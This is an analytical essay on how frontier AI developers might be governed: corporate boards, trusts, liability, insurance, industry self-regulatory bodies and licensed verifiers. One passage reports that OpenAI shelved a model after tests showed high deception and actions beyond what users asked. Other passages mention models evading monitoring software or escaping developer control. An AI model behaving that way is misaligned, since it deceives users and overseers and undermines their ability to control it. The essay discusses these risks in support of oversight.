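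On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had been "not consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were waiting for a share sale that would have made them rich. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were off the board. Caputo writes that the new directors seemed less worried about catastrophic harms, and that almost half of the company's safety researchers had left by October 2024.

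The directors had the legal right to remove Altman, but that right gave them little power once the staff were ready to quit. The case is an imperfect test of boards, because the directors had accused Altman of a lack of candour, not of launching something dangerous, and they explained themselves so badly that employees had little reason to side with them. A board that caught a chief executive hiding a failed safety test might do better.

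A company's board can act on a worrying test result only if it finds out about it. Caputo describes how OpenAI handled such warnings in 2024. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to alert the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members, who rotated every year and had no protection against removal. If the group decided a risk wasn't real, it could recommend doing nothing. The board was therefore supposed to check the chief executive using information from people the chief executive had picked. Caputo would borrow protections from bodies like the Federal Reserve. The board would have to ratify appointments, members would be hard to remove, and their funding would not depend on the company's growth. Even then, Caputo thinks some external regulation would be necessary.

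OpenAI next planned a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control. It dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there. Under the deal OpenAI reached with them in October 2025, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

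The attorneys general also attached conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI set up in 2024 with Altman among its first members, now belongs to the Foundation and can order precautions or stop a release. Its chair may attend the company's board meetings as an observer but may not be a member of the board. OpenAI must also give notice before making significant changes to its governance.

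On paper, these protections are stronger than anything the 2023 board had. But at the start, the committee's chair was the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board, so the two boards had nearly the same members. The conditions are also weak evidence for self-government, because two state governments had to extract them. They may not last, either. One observer told Fortune (2026) that it would be no surprise for OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure got in the way of a stock market listing.

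Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original mission through the courts. After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a jury rejected his claims on 18 May 2026 because he had missed a three-year deadline for suing (Fortune, 2026). The judge agreed and dismissed the case, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The jury never reached the question of whether OpenAI had abandoned its non-profit mission, although OpenAI's lawyer said the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts", according to the Daily Journal. That question went unanswered even though one of the richest people in the world had paid for the lawsuit.

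### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic tried to solve the same problem with special shares. It too is a public benefit corporation, with the stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That status protects directors from investors who might sue over a decision that put safety ahead of profit, but it does much less to force directors to make such a decision. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, so members of the public can't sue on those grounds even if the company endangers them.

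Anthropic has an unusual body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to go public, describes the trust as independent, with trustees who have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds one special share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors. In October 2026 they were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz comments that this looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body.

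One other share belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on nearly everything else shareholders decide, including the election of directors the trust doesn't pick. Public shareholders split the remaining 49.9 per cent, so they will generally lose any vote on which the founders agree. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the founders would keep this control even if they gave away 98 per cent of their shares. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent. The founders lose their special vote once their company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days.

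This is about as strong a protection against impatient investors as corporate law allows. It is less clear who could stop the founders. The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the founders' vote decides the other three. But 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, describes an exception for one of the trust's seats. If the trust names someone to that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of the employees. The trust's four-to-three majority depends on that seat. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee. KSL reports that she can do so because the company has used an exemption from the stock exchange's usual rules. Presumably for these reasons, Mowshowitz concludes that the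 founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees brought OpenAI's chief executive back in 2023.

The trust has also been slow to use its power. Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. One of them resigned in May, and the seat was still empty when Anthropic filed in late October, leaving three directors appointed by the trust and three others. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) writes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

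Outsiders also could not easily check what might end the trust. In June, Fortune reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it. Loops found no such power in the company's charter and inferred it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

### Ethics boards

Some companies have tried a milder option, an ethics advisory panel. In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders. Employees objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and others objected to another member, the head of a drone company. Google shut the council down little more than a week after announcing it.

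The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, lasted about three years. In June 2022, Axon announced that it would develop Taser-carrying drones for schools without first consulting the board on that plan, and nine of the board's members resigned. Axon paused the project amid the uproar, but public resignation is the only real leverage an advisory board has, and its members can use it only once.

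Google DeepMind now has an internal Responsibility and Safety Council that recommends whether to go ahead with a model. The council can follow the work more closely than outside advisers could, but its members are company employees.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

The best recent evidence for self-government comes from OpenAI, which decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI had expected a major improvement on the model's predecessor, especially at working without human help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). No law required OpenAI to hold the model back. Its own staff ran the tests, found the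 problem before any customer did and stopped the launch, as the theory predicts.

How much the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra proves depends on how much business OpenAI gave up. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so customers had plenty to buy. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Customers would also have noticed the faults quickly, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to cancel the model. A much harder case would be a model that customers love but that makes it a little easier for someone to build a weapon.

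The public also learned of the decision by luck, because OpenAI confirmed it only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the company has faced a similar choice and gone ahead. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. It also made the decision while Washington was paying close attention, in the same week that it signed the White House accord, so the threat of regulation may deserve some of the credit. Still, cancelling a launch is better evidence of a commitment to safety than publishing principles, and people who say that developers will never give up a product for safety have to explain this decision.

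### How liability would work

When self-government fails, victims can sue. They usually have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, which courts apply to some defective products and unusually dangerous activities, they don't have to prove carelessness.

This approach is appealing because nobody has to write detailed safety rules. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and removes a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would do $5 billion of damage. It prevents $50 million of damage on average. A developer that expects to pay for its accidents will take that precaution and skip any that cost more than they save. The company knows its own technology and can look for the cheapest way to make it safe.

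Liability gives a company too little reason to take precautions when the damage it could cause exceeds what the company is worth. Imagine a company worth $1.5 trillion whose model could help someone start a pandemic that does $15 trillion of damage. A precaution that costs $30 billion would cut the chance of this from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It would save the world $150 billion on average. But the shareholders can't lose more than $1.5 trillion, so it would save them only $15 billion, and they are better off without it. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". The largest developers are now so valuable that this problem arises only with enormous disasters, but for a start-up worth $2 billion it arises with much smaller ones. After a severe enough disaster, there may also be no courts left to hear a lawsuit.

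Liability is also weaker when harms are hard to trace, even if they are small. A criminal who used AI to plan an attack may have consulted three models and a textbook. A developer sued over the attack will argue that the criminal caused the harm and that the same information was available elsewhere, and most of the evidence about what its model contributed will be in its own records. If a model gives slightly bad medical advice to ten million people, few will know they have a claim. Musk's case shows that even a very wealthy plaintiff can lose by missing a filing deadline.

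Courts could correct for some of this. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that they award punitive damages when a failure does limited harm but could have caused a catastrophe. A developer would then pay for the harm it risked as well as the harm it caused. But this requires a smaller accident to happen first, and a judge willing to set damages for a catastrophe that didn't happen.

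### Compulsory insurance

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay that the Institute for Law and AI republished in 2026, proposes making developers buy liability insurance as an alternative to private verifiers whom developers choose and pay. An insurer that misjudges a risk has to pay the claim out of its own capital, while an auditor usually collects the same fee whether or not its judgement was right.

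Steam boilers offer a good precedent for oversight by insurers. Boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the ones it covered. Factory owners had to let the engineers in to get a policy. An AI insurer could likewise demand to see a developer's tests before quoting a price. Suppose it sells $10 billion of cover and puts the chance of a full claim at 1 per cent a year. It must charge at least $100 million a year. If better security halves the chance, the premium can fall by $50 million. An executive who would ignore a remote chance of ruin might still improve security for a saving that appears in this year's accounts.

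Insurers would have very little data on which to base these prices. A car insurer can learn from millions of past crashes, but no AI system has yet caused the sort of catastrophe the policy would cover, and developers replace their models every few months. Insurers might still be able to set workable prices, since they already cover satellites and terrorism with fairly thin records. A rough price from somebody with money at stake may be better than an auditor's verbal description of the risk, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

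Insurers also rely on their customers having accidents at different times. If one house burns down, the premiums from thousands of others pay for it. But a flaw in a widely used AI model could produce claims in many countries on the same day. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, which suggests that they are reluctant to cover this risk.

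The most serious difficulty with insurance is the size of the possible losses. Japanese law required the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant to have 120 billion yen of cover. The government later put the cost of the 2011 accident at more than 21 trillion yen, so the cover came to less than 1 per cent, and the state had to rescue the company. No insurer could write a policy for a $15 trillion pandemic. For a developer worth $1.5 trillion, even a $10 billion policy would add little to what it already stands to lose. The policy would be useful mainly because the insurer would inspect the developer and set a price based on what it found. For the start-up worth $2 billion, the same policy would raise the money at stake to $12 billion.

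Insurance also has the same gaps as liability law. An insurer pays only if its customer is liable, so it has no reason to charge for harm that nobody can trace or that courts won't blame on the developer. A developer could also choose an insurer that charges little, asks few questions and has little capital. That insurer would collect premiums for years and go bankrupt on the first big claim. To prevent this, a government would have to set the minimum cover, check that insurers could pay, and stop any developer without a policy.

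## The case for an industry-funded regulator supervised by government

Developers understand their own models better than any official does, but each has reasons to judge itself leniently. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is meant to make them police one another, under a government agency that can overrule them.

In April, Thomas (2026), then a student at Harvard Law School, argued for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. The SRO would act as the outside enforcer in the race between companies A and B, but both companies would have to join it and would help run it.

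### How FINRA works

The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. A firm can't trade securities unless it joins. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

When FINRA wants to change how brokers must supervise their staff, it drafts a rule, the public comments, and the SEC decides whether to approve it, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. FINRA's examiners check whether firms obey. FINRA can fine a firm that doesn't, order it to compensate its customers, suspend it, or permanently bar it from the business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. If FINRA is too lenient with a firm,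 the SEC can bring its own case.

Thomas thinks AI needs such a regulator for much the same reasons as finance. The people who know how to judge a frontier model mostly work for developers, and a body funded by industry fees can pay enough to hire some of them. It can also update a test without waiting for Congress. And an SRO set up by law can openly coordinate launch delays among rivals, who could face an antitrust suit if they agreed to delay privately.

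Congress could achieve all of this without an SRO by letting an ordinary agency charge fees, pay engineers $1 million a year and skip the slower rulemaking procedures. Thomas concedes this but points out that Congress has never given a direct regulator all of these freedoms, while it has repeatedly given them to SROs.

### Power grids and nuclear reactors

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does a similar job for the power grid. The industry founded NERC's predecessor in 1968, after a huge blackout, and for decades its standards were voluntary. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people, and investigators found that the utility where it began had violated several of those standards. Congress gave the standards legal force two years later, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

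The nuclear industry is the best example of peer pressure working. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which no government agency supervises. Its inspectors, many of them on loan from other utilities, visit each plant every couple of years and grade it. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know how it did.

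Utilities cared about one another's grades because a meltdown at one plant could have closed reactors everywhere. They could also be frank with one another, since most had a local monopoly and lost no customers by teaching another how to run a safer plant. Insurers used INPO's findings, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut a plant down.

The threat of closure mattered a great deal. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

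AI developers share some of these conditions. There are few of them, and the public tends to blame them together. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. But the developers compete for the same customers, and sharing a safety technique can reveal how a company trains its models. When one developer has an embarrassing accident, its rivals may gain business. The developers also have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A law could create one, but OpenAI and Anthropic would still be more wary of each other than two electricity companies in different states are.

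### The 2026 proposals

The idea became popular with developers after the government started intervening without a settled procedure. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 model, and OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Google published a policy paper that month proposing a body modeled on FINRA, which Google called a "FARO". Google wanted the rules to cover foreign models too, with each country eventually testing its own companies' models and accepting other countries' approvals.

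On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a proposal for a Frontier AI Standards Body. The leading developers would pay for it, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. It would test models for dangerous abilities, working with government laboratories on national security. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition of selling a model in the United States.

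*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) says the testing period is up to 30 days before release, while *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) says it is at least 30 days. Under the first version, a developer could comply by handing over a model the week before launch.

Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the proposal, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of developers. Carmi Levy, an independent analyst, called it a "self-serving roadmap". Levy has a point about the motive, since developers had just experienced the alternative. But brokers also prefer FINRA to a disorderly market, and their preference doesn't make FINRA useless.

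Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, which carried the report, said it was unclear what the regulator would test or who would pay for it.

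| Proposal | Board | Who pays | Government supervisor | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | One seat for each developer, plus independent directors | Developers, through fees | A new agency | Yes, by law |
| Hassabis, July | Independent experts and open-source representatives, probably with developers | Leading developers | The federal government | Voluntary at first |
| Bessent plan, July | Not public | Not public | SEC | Not public |
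| Thomas, July | Independent majority; developers elect the rest | Computing providers, through a levy | An agency built from an existing Commerce Department centre | Yes, by law |

### What happened to the White House plan

Officials circulated a draft executive order calling for an AI self-regulatory organization, but it seems to have stalled within weeks, by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

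In late September the White House chose the voluntary accord instead. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making industry self-regulation Washington's response to the summer's safety failures, though the accord's text leaves room for future "laws or regulations". The Straits Times reported that Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, without naming possible members.

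On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chair of the SEC, which supervises FINRA. Bessent is also a member (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton and Bessent are probably the people in the administration most likely to revive the plan. But the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and the White House appears to have neither revived the plan nor formally dropped it. Hassabis had wanted the new body to be running by the end of the year.

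Thomas argues that an executive order couldn't have created a true FINRA for AI, because only Congress can make membership compulsory and the rules binding. In the meantime, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, protect it from antitrust suits, and have agencies buy only from companies that follow its standards.

### Thomas's design

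Thomas's July article makes the most detailed proposal. Under it, any company with a model that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train would have to obey the SRO, and the American companies would be voting members. The supervising agency would control that threshold, because members could otherwise use it to keep newcomers from voting or to load them with costs.

In April, Thomas proposed a board seat for every developer. By July, he preferred that developers jointly elect a smaller number of governors, so that no company would be guaranteed a seat it could use to push rules that hurt its rivals. Independent governors, with no significant business ties to the industry, would outnumber those elected by developers by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.

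A board of 12 might therefore have seven independent governors and five from industry. If the industry governors voted together, they would still need two independents to win a vote, so the choice of independents matters. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each candidate, who would then need the support of a majority of the industry governors and, separately, a majority of the sitting independents. The supervising agency could veto the appointment. After that, only the board could remove a governor, which would protect the SRO from a president who can dismiss the heads of agencies (a later section discusses that power).

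Thomas wants governors whom both sides respect, but three of the five industry governors could block anybody. They would probably reject a candidate who had called for a halt to training larger models, and they might reject one merely known for being difficult. The independents could block a developer's friend in return, so the likely result is a board of moderates. Such a board would be fine for routine disputes but less reassuring if it ever had to stop a launch worth billions of dollars. Dropping the industry's veto would fix this but make developers somewhat less willing to cooperate.

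A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the SRO, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. Everyone who runs AI on American computers would therefore contribute, including users of foreign models, and no developer could threaten to withhold its fee. A levy of 0.1 per cent on $500 billion of computing would raise $500 million, enough to pay 500 engineers the $1 million a year that Thomas takes as the going rate. The law would set a minimum and maximum rate for the levy, so companies angry with the SRO couldn't deprive it of funds.

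This is clearly better than membership fees, but it doesn't fully separate the SRO from developers. Google sells computing power and trains frontier models on it, and Amazon and Microsoft are big computing providers with large stakes in developers.

The supervising agency's most important power would be to write rules when the SRO wouldn't. Thomas expects that, without pressure, the SRO would write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. The energy commission can order NERC to propose a standard on a given subject but can do little if the proposal is weak. The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules. Thomas would give the agency both powers. If models began evading the software that monitors them, the agency could set a deadline for the SRO to propose a rule on monitoring, and impose its own if the proposal never came or was too weak. Developers would rather write the rule themselves,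 so the threat should usually be enough.

But this threatens an SRO only if the agency could write a decent rule. Thomas would build the agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's group for testing advanced models. In July Kahn reported that CAISI's director had resigned after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its original choice for the job because that person had worked for Anthropic. A supervisor in that state would pose little threat to an SRO. The design spares the government from hiring hundreds of experts, but the agency would still need some.

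Examiners would audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. They would also audit models used only internally. If a model scored above a limit on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have to run further tests and fix what they revealed before launching. If the developer launched anyway, the April version would let the SRO suspend the model and fine the company. By July, Thomas was leaving suspensions and large fines mainly to the government agency, while the SRO would handle lighter penalties such as extra testing.

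Developers' own safety staff would also get some protection. Each company would name safety officers to a joint committee with direct access to the SRO's board. The officers might need an SRO licence to sign off on tests, and could lose it for signing something false. An officer under pressure to approve a launch could then refuse on the grounds that it would end their career, a stronger argument than most safety teams have now.

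Foreign companies would have to follow the rules but would not get a vote. Cloud companies couldn't offer a foreign model until it had passed. Businesses could use a foreign model with freely downloadable weights only if that version was on an approved list. Thomas admits that a determined individual could still get around this.

### Capture, and what FINRA's record shows

The obvious fear about an industry-funded regulator is that the industry will capture it, and FINRA's predecessor is a good example. In the early 1990s the National Association of Securities Dealers both ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed its dealers. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers in many popular stocks almost never quoted an odd number of eighths, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Someone who bought 1,000 shares and sold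 them at the same quotes lost at least $250 to the dealers, when a gap of one eighth would have cost $125. The SEC later concluded that the association had failed to police the dealers properly, and required more public members on its board.

Thomas expects developers to support enforcement because they want the SRO to scrutinise their rivals. This case weakens that argument. Companies have that incentive when a rule hurts some of them more than others, but not when they all profit from the same bad practice, as the dealers did. Frontier developers also have a shared interest, since they would all like testing to be quick.

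More recently, critics have complained that FINRA is too lenient. Kahn reports that FINRA labelled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to apply that label to high-risk firms. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, found at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. The problem would be worse in AI. A $10 million fine would equal less than an hour and a half of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

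Thomas's main reply is that an AI body would have perhaps a dozen members to watch. Bernie Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, could hide among thousands of brokers, but nobody would overlook OpenAI. Thomas is right that misconduct is easier to detect among so few members. The SEC also missed Madoff, despite detailed tips, so direct government oversight doesn't guarantee detection either. But having few members makes punishment harder. FINRA can expel a small brokerage with little effect on the public, while suspending OpenAI's main model would disrupt the work of millions of people. The body would also depend heavily on the goodwill of each member because it would have so few.

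Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to companies paying credit rating agencies to rate their debt, a practice that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They don't think a majority of public governors solves the problem, because governors' interests can change. They would fund different parts of the body's work from different sources. Only money from outside the industry could pay for defining "safe". Developers could pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public service would run the tests. Developers would also have to commit money and access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

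That would remove much of the risk of capture, but also much of an SRO's appeal to developers, who support the idea largely because they would help write the rules. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*, Steele (2026) similarly concludes from finance that self-regulatory bodies can do a narrow job but can't replace public oversight.

### From voluntary to compulsory

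Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the AI safety non-profit LawZero, said he understood Hassabis's practical reasons for starting with a voluntary system. But he wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

Hassabis wants to wait because he thinks nobody should make a test compulsory before knowing that it works. A bad test could block a safe model or, worse, certify a dangerous one. Nguyen and colleagues agree that the science is immature, and suggest certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because a single test result soon goes out of date.

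Still, "once the tests have proved effective" sets no deadline, and the companies taking the tests would have a say in when that condition was met. Power grid standards became mandatory only after almost four decades and a second huge blackout. While testing is voluntary, a developer can also take part when its models pass easily and drop out when one doesn't. The politics are unhelpful too, because the executive order on AI that Trump signed in June rules out using it to create compulsory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

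Bengio's demand and Hassabis's worry are compatible. A law could make testing compulsory after, say, 18 months unless the supervising agency published reasons for a delay. That would leave time to improve the tests, and developers who wanted sensible tests would have a good reason to help.

### One body or several

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that FINRA is a model anyone can copy. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, said that exchanges would lead while the government kept a loaded shotgun behind the door. In 1975, after self-regulation had left gaps, Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change the exchanges' rules. Cato expects the same to happen in AI. If the private body can block a product worth billions, courts and politicians will want the government to supervise it closely, and close supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation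 was supposed to avoid. (How much of this power a private body may lawfully hold is a matter for a later section.)

How bad this is depends on what one wants from an SRO. Cato accepts that some of the shift toward federal control was justified, and anyone mainly worried about weak enforcement will see the 1975 changes as a fix. FINRA can still change a rule in months, which is faster than Congress usually acts, but in 2026 OpenAI released new models within weeks of each other.

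Cato prefers several specialised private bodies, each supervised by an agency that already knows the subject. One for hacking risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them, and only government could compel evidence or block a launch. A model built for one task could skip tests irrelevant to that task.

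This plan suits narrow products better than frontier models, which can both write malware and explain virology. A frontier developer would need to satisfy several agencies before each launch, and would have an incentive to argue that a given risk belonged to the most lenient one. It is also unclear which agency would handle a model that escapes its developer's control, because no existing agency specialises in that risk, which Cato itself takes seriously.

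## The case for licensed private verifiers

An SRO has no competitors, so developers have to use its tests even if they are slow or out of date. Some people would rather have several private bodies compete to check developers, with the government licensing these bodies and able to revoke their licences. The earlier table lists them as independent verification organizations (IVOs). They have become popular with American legislators, and a bipartisan bill in Congress centres on them.

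### How a regulatory market works

The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that government decide what outcome it wants and license private regulators, which may be for-profit or not-for-profit. Each company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would work out how to supervise it. Government would then check whether the outcome is good enough.

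Suppose a government decides that self-driving cars may kill at most one person per 100 million miles. One private regulator might put monitoring software in every car, while another runs a demanding test track. Car makers can pick whichever regulator is cheaper or more convenient. If the cars that passed the test track kill two people per 100 million miles, the government revokes that regulator's licence. The regulators compete on price and convenience but, as Clark and Hadfield state explicitly, not on how far they achieve the public's goals.

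The government in this example doesn't need to know whether software or test tracks work better. Private regulators also have more incentive than government officials to invent better methods, because a better method wins them customers but may only bring an official more work.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) developed the idea, urging governments to act quickly but conceding that such markets wouldn't work in all circumstances. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, but by then he too supported a market in AI testing companies.

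Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, adapted the idea for frontier developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). Private bodies would write the technical standards and design the tests and audits. Ball expects AI agents to let small teams do far more intellectual work than they can now. Nobody yet knows how best to organise such teams, so he wants several organisations to try different methods.

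Ball would also make the system voluntary. A developer that opted in and earned a certificate would be protected from lawsuits over what customers did with its models. This is easier to get through a legislature than a mandate, but people harmed by those uses could no longer sue the developer. It would also weaken the courts, which are the main outside check on a developer that governs itself. If the verifier were careless, victims would lose their claim and get little in return.

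Fathom, a non-profit that also donates to AVERI, has turned the idea into model legislation and promotes it to policymakers around the country. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI moves too fast to write perfect rules and leave them fixed. Fathom takes no corporate donations, but it doesn't ask the same of verifiers, which it wants to compete in a market.

### Counting disasters that haven't happened

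AI catastrophes, unlike road deaths, will hopefully be too rare for a government to judge verifiers by counting them. Suppose the developers approved by a careless verifier each have a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, while those approved by a careful verifier each have a 0.1 per cent chance. If each verifier watches five developers for ten years, the careful one has a 95 per cent chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 60 per cent chance (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). The government will therefore probably see no catastrophes under either verifier in those ten years, and the careless one may well have more customers because it is quicker and cheaper.

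This is a serious problem for a system that relies on outcomes. If the government can't wait for results, it has to judge the verifiers' methods, which requires the kind of experts the market was supposed to make unnecessary. It would need fewer of them than an agency that tested every model itself, because it would review perhaps five verifiers' methods and repeat a sample of their tests.

The government could also judge verifiers by their clients' near misses, such as a model getting partly out of its developer's control. These are much more common than models killing people, and a verifier whose clients have many of them is probably doing something wrong. But the government can only use this evidence if developers have to report it.

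### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The most developed version of the idea is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (*FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the duties increase with company size.

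| Developer | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None, but it must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit and continuing IVO assessment |

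Anthropic took in more than three times the $5 billion revenue threshold in a single quarter of 2026, so the leading companies would qualify as very large. But a company must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it sold anything. Without revenue, it wouldn't count as large either, so it would also escape the yearly audit. A developer that wanted to build a very powerful model in secret would closely resemble such a venture.

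King also complains that officials may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If somebody trains an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the law won't cover it. King would let officials move the threshold in either direction and extend the law to any model that scored high enough on tests of dangerous abilities. Both changes are easy to make, and it's hard to see a good argument against them.

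### The yearly compliance audit

A large developer would have to write, publish and comply with its own safety framework. This is a big change from the Seoul commitments, because it would be illegal for a developer to break its framework. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks' contents.

The developer must hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it has followed the framework. The auditor doesn't need a licence but must be competent and have staff or contractors who know about frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports any material departures from the framework and whether the people in charge of carrying it out have enough authority. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

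The auditor can see unredacted documents and interview staff, but the developer can make the auditor read everything on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who has to memorise a 200-page test report will miss things and will struggle to defend a critical finding that the company disputes.

Auditors also don't assess the framework's quality beyond the government's minimum. King compares this to a professor who skims an essay to check that it answers the question, without judging the argument. A developer that found its framework inconvenient could weaken it and publish its reasons up to 30 days later, and the next audit would test the developer against the weaker version.

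### The continuing IVO assessment

Very large developers must also hire a licensed IVO, which judges whether the company's framework, management and precautions are adequate. The assessment covers both the models the company sells and those it uses only internally.

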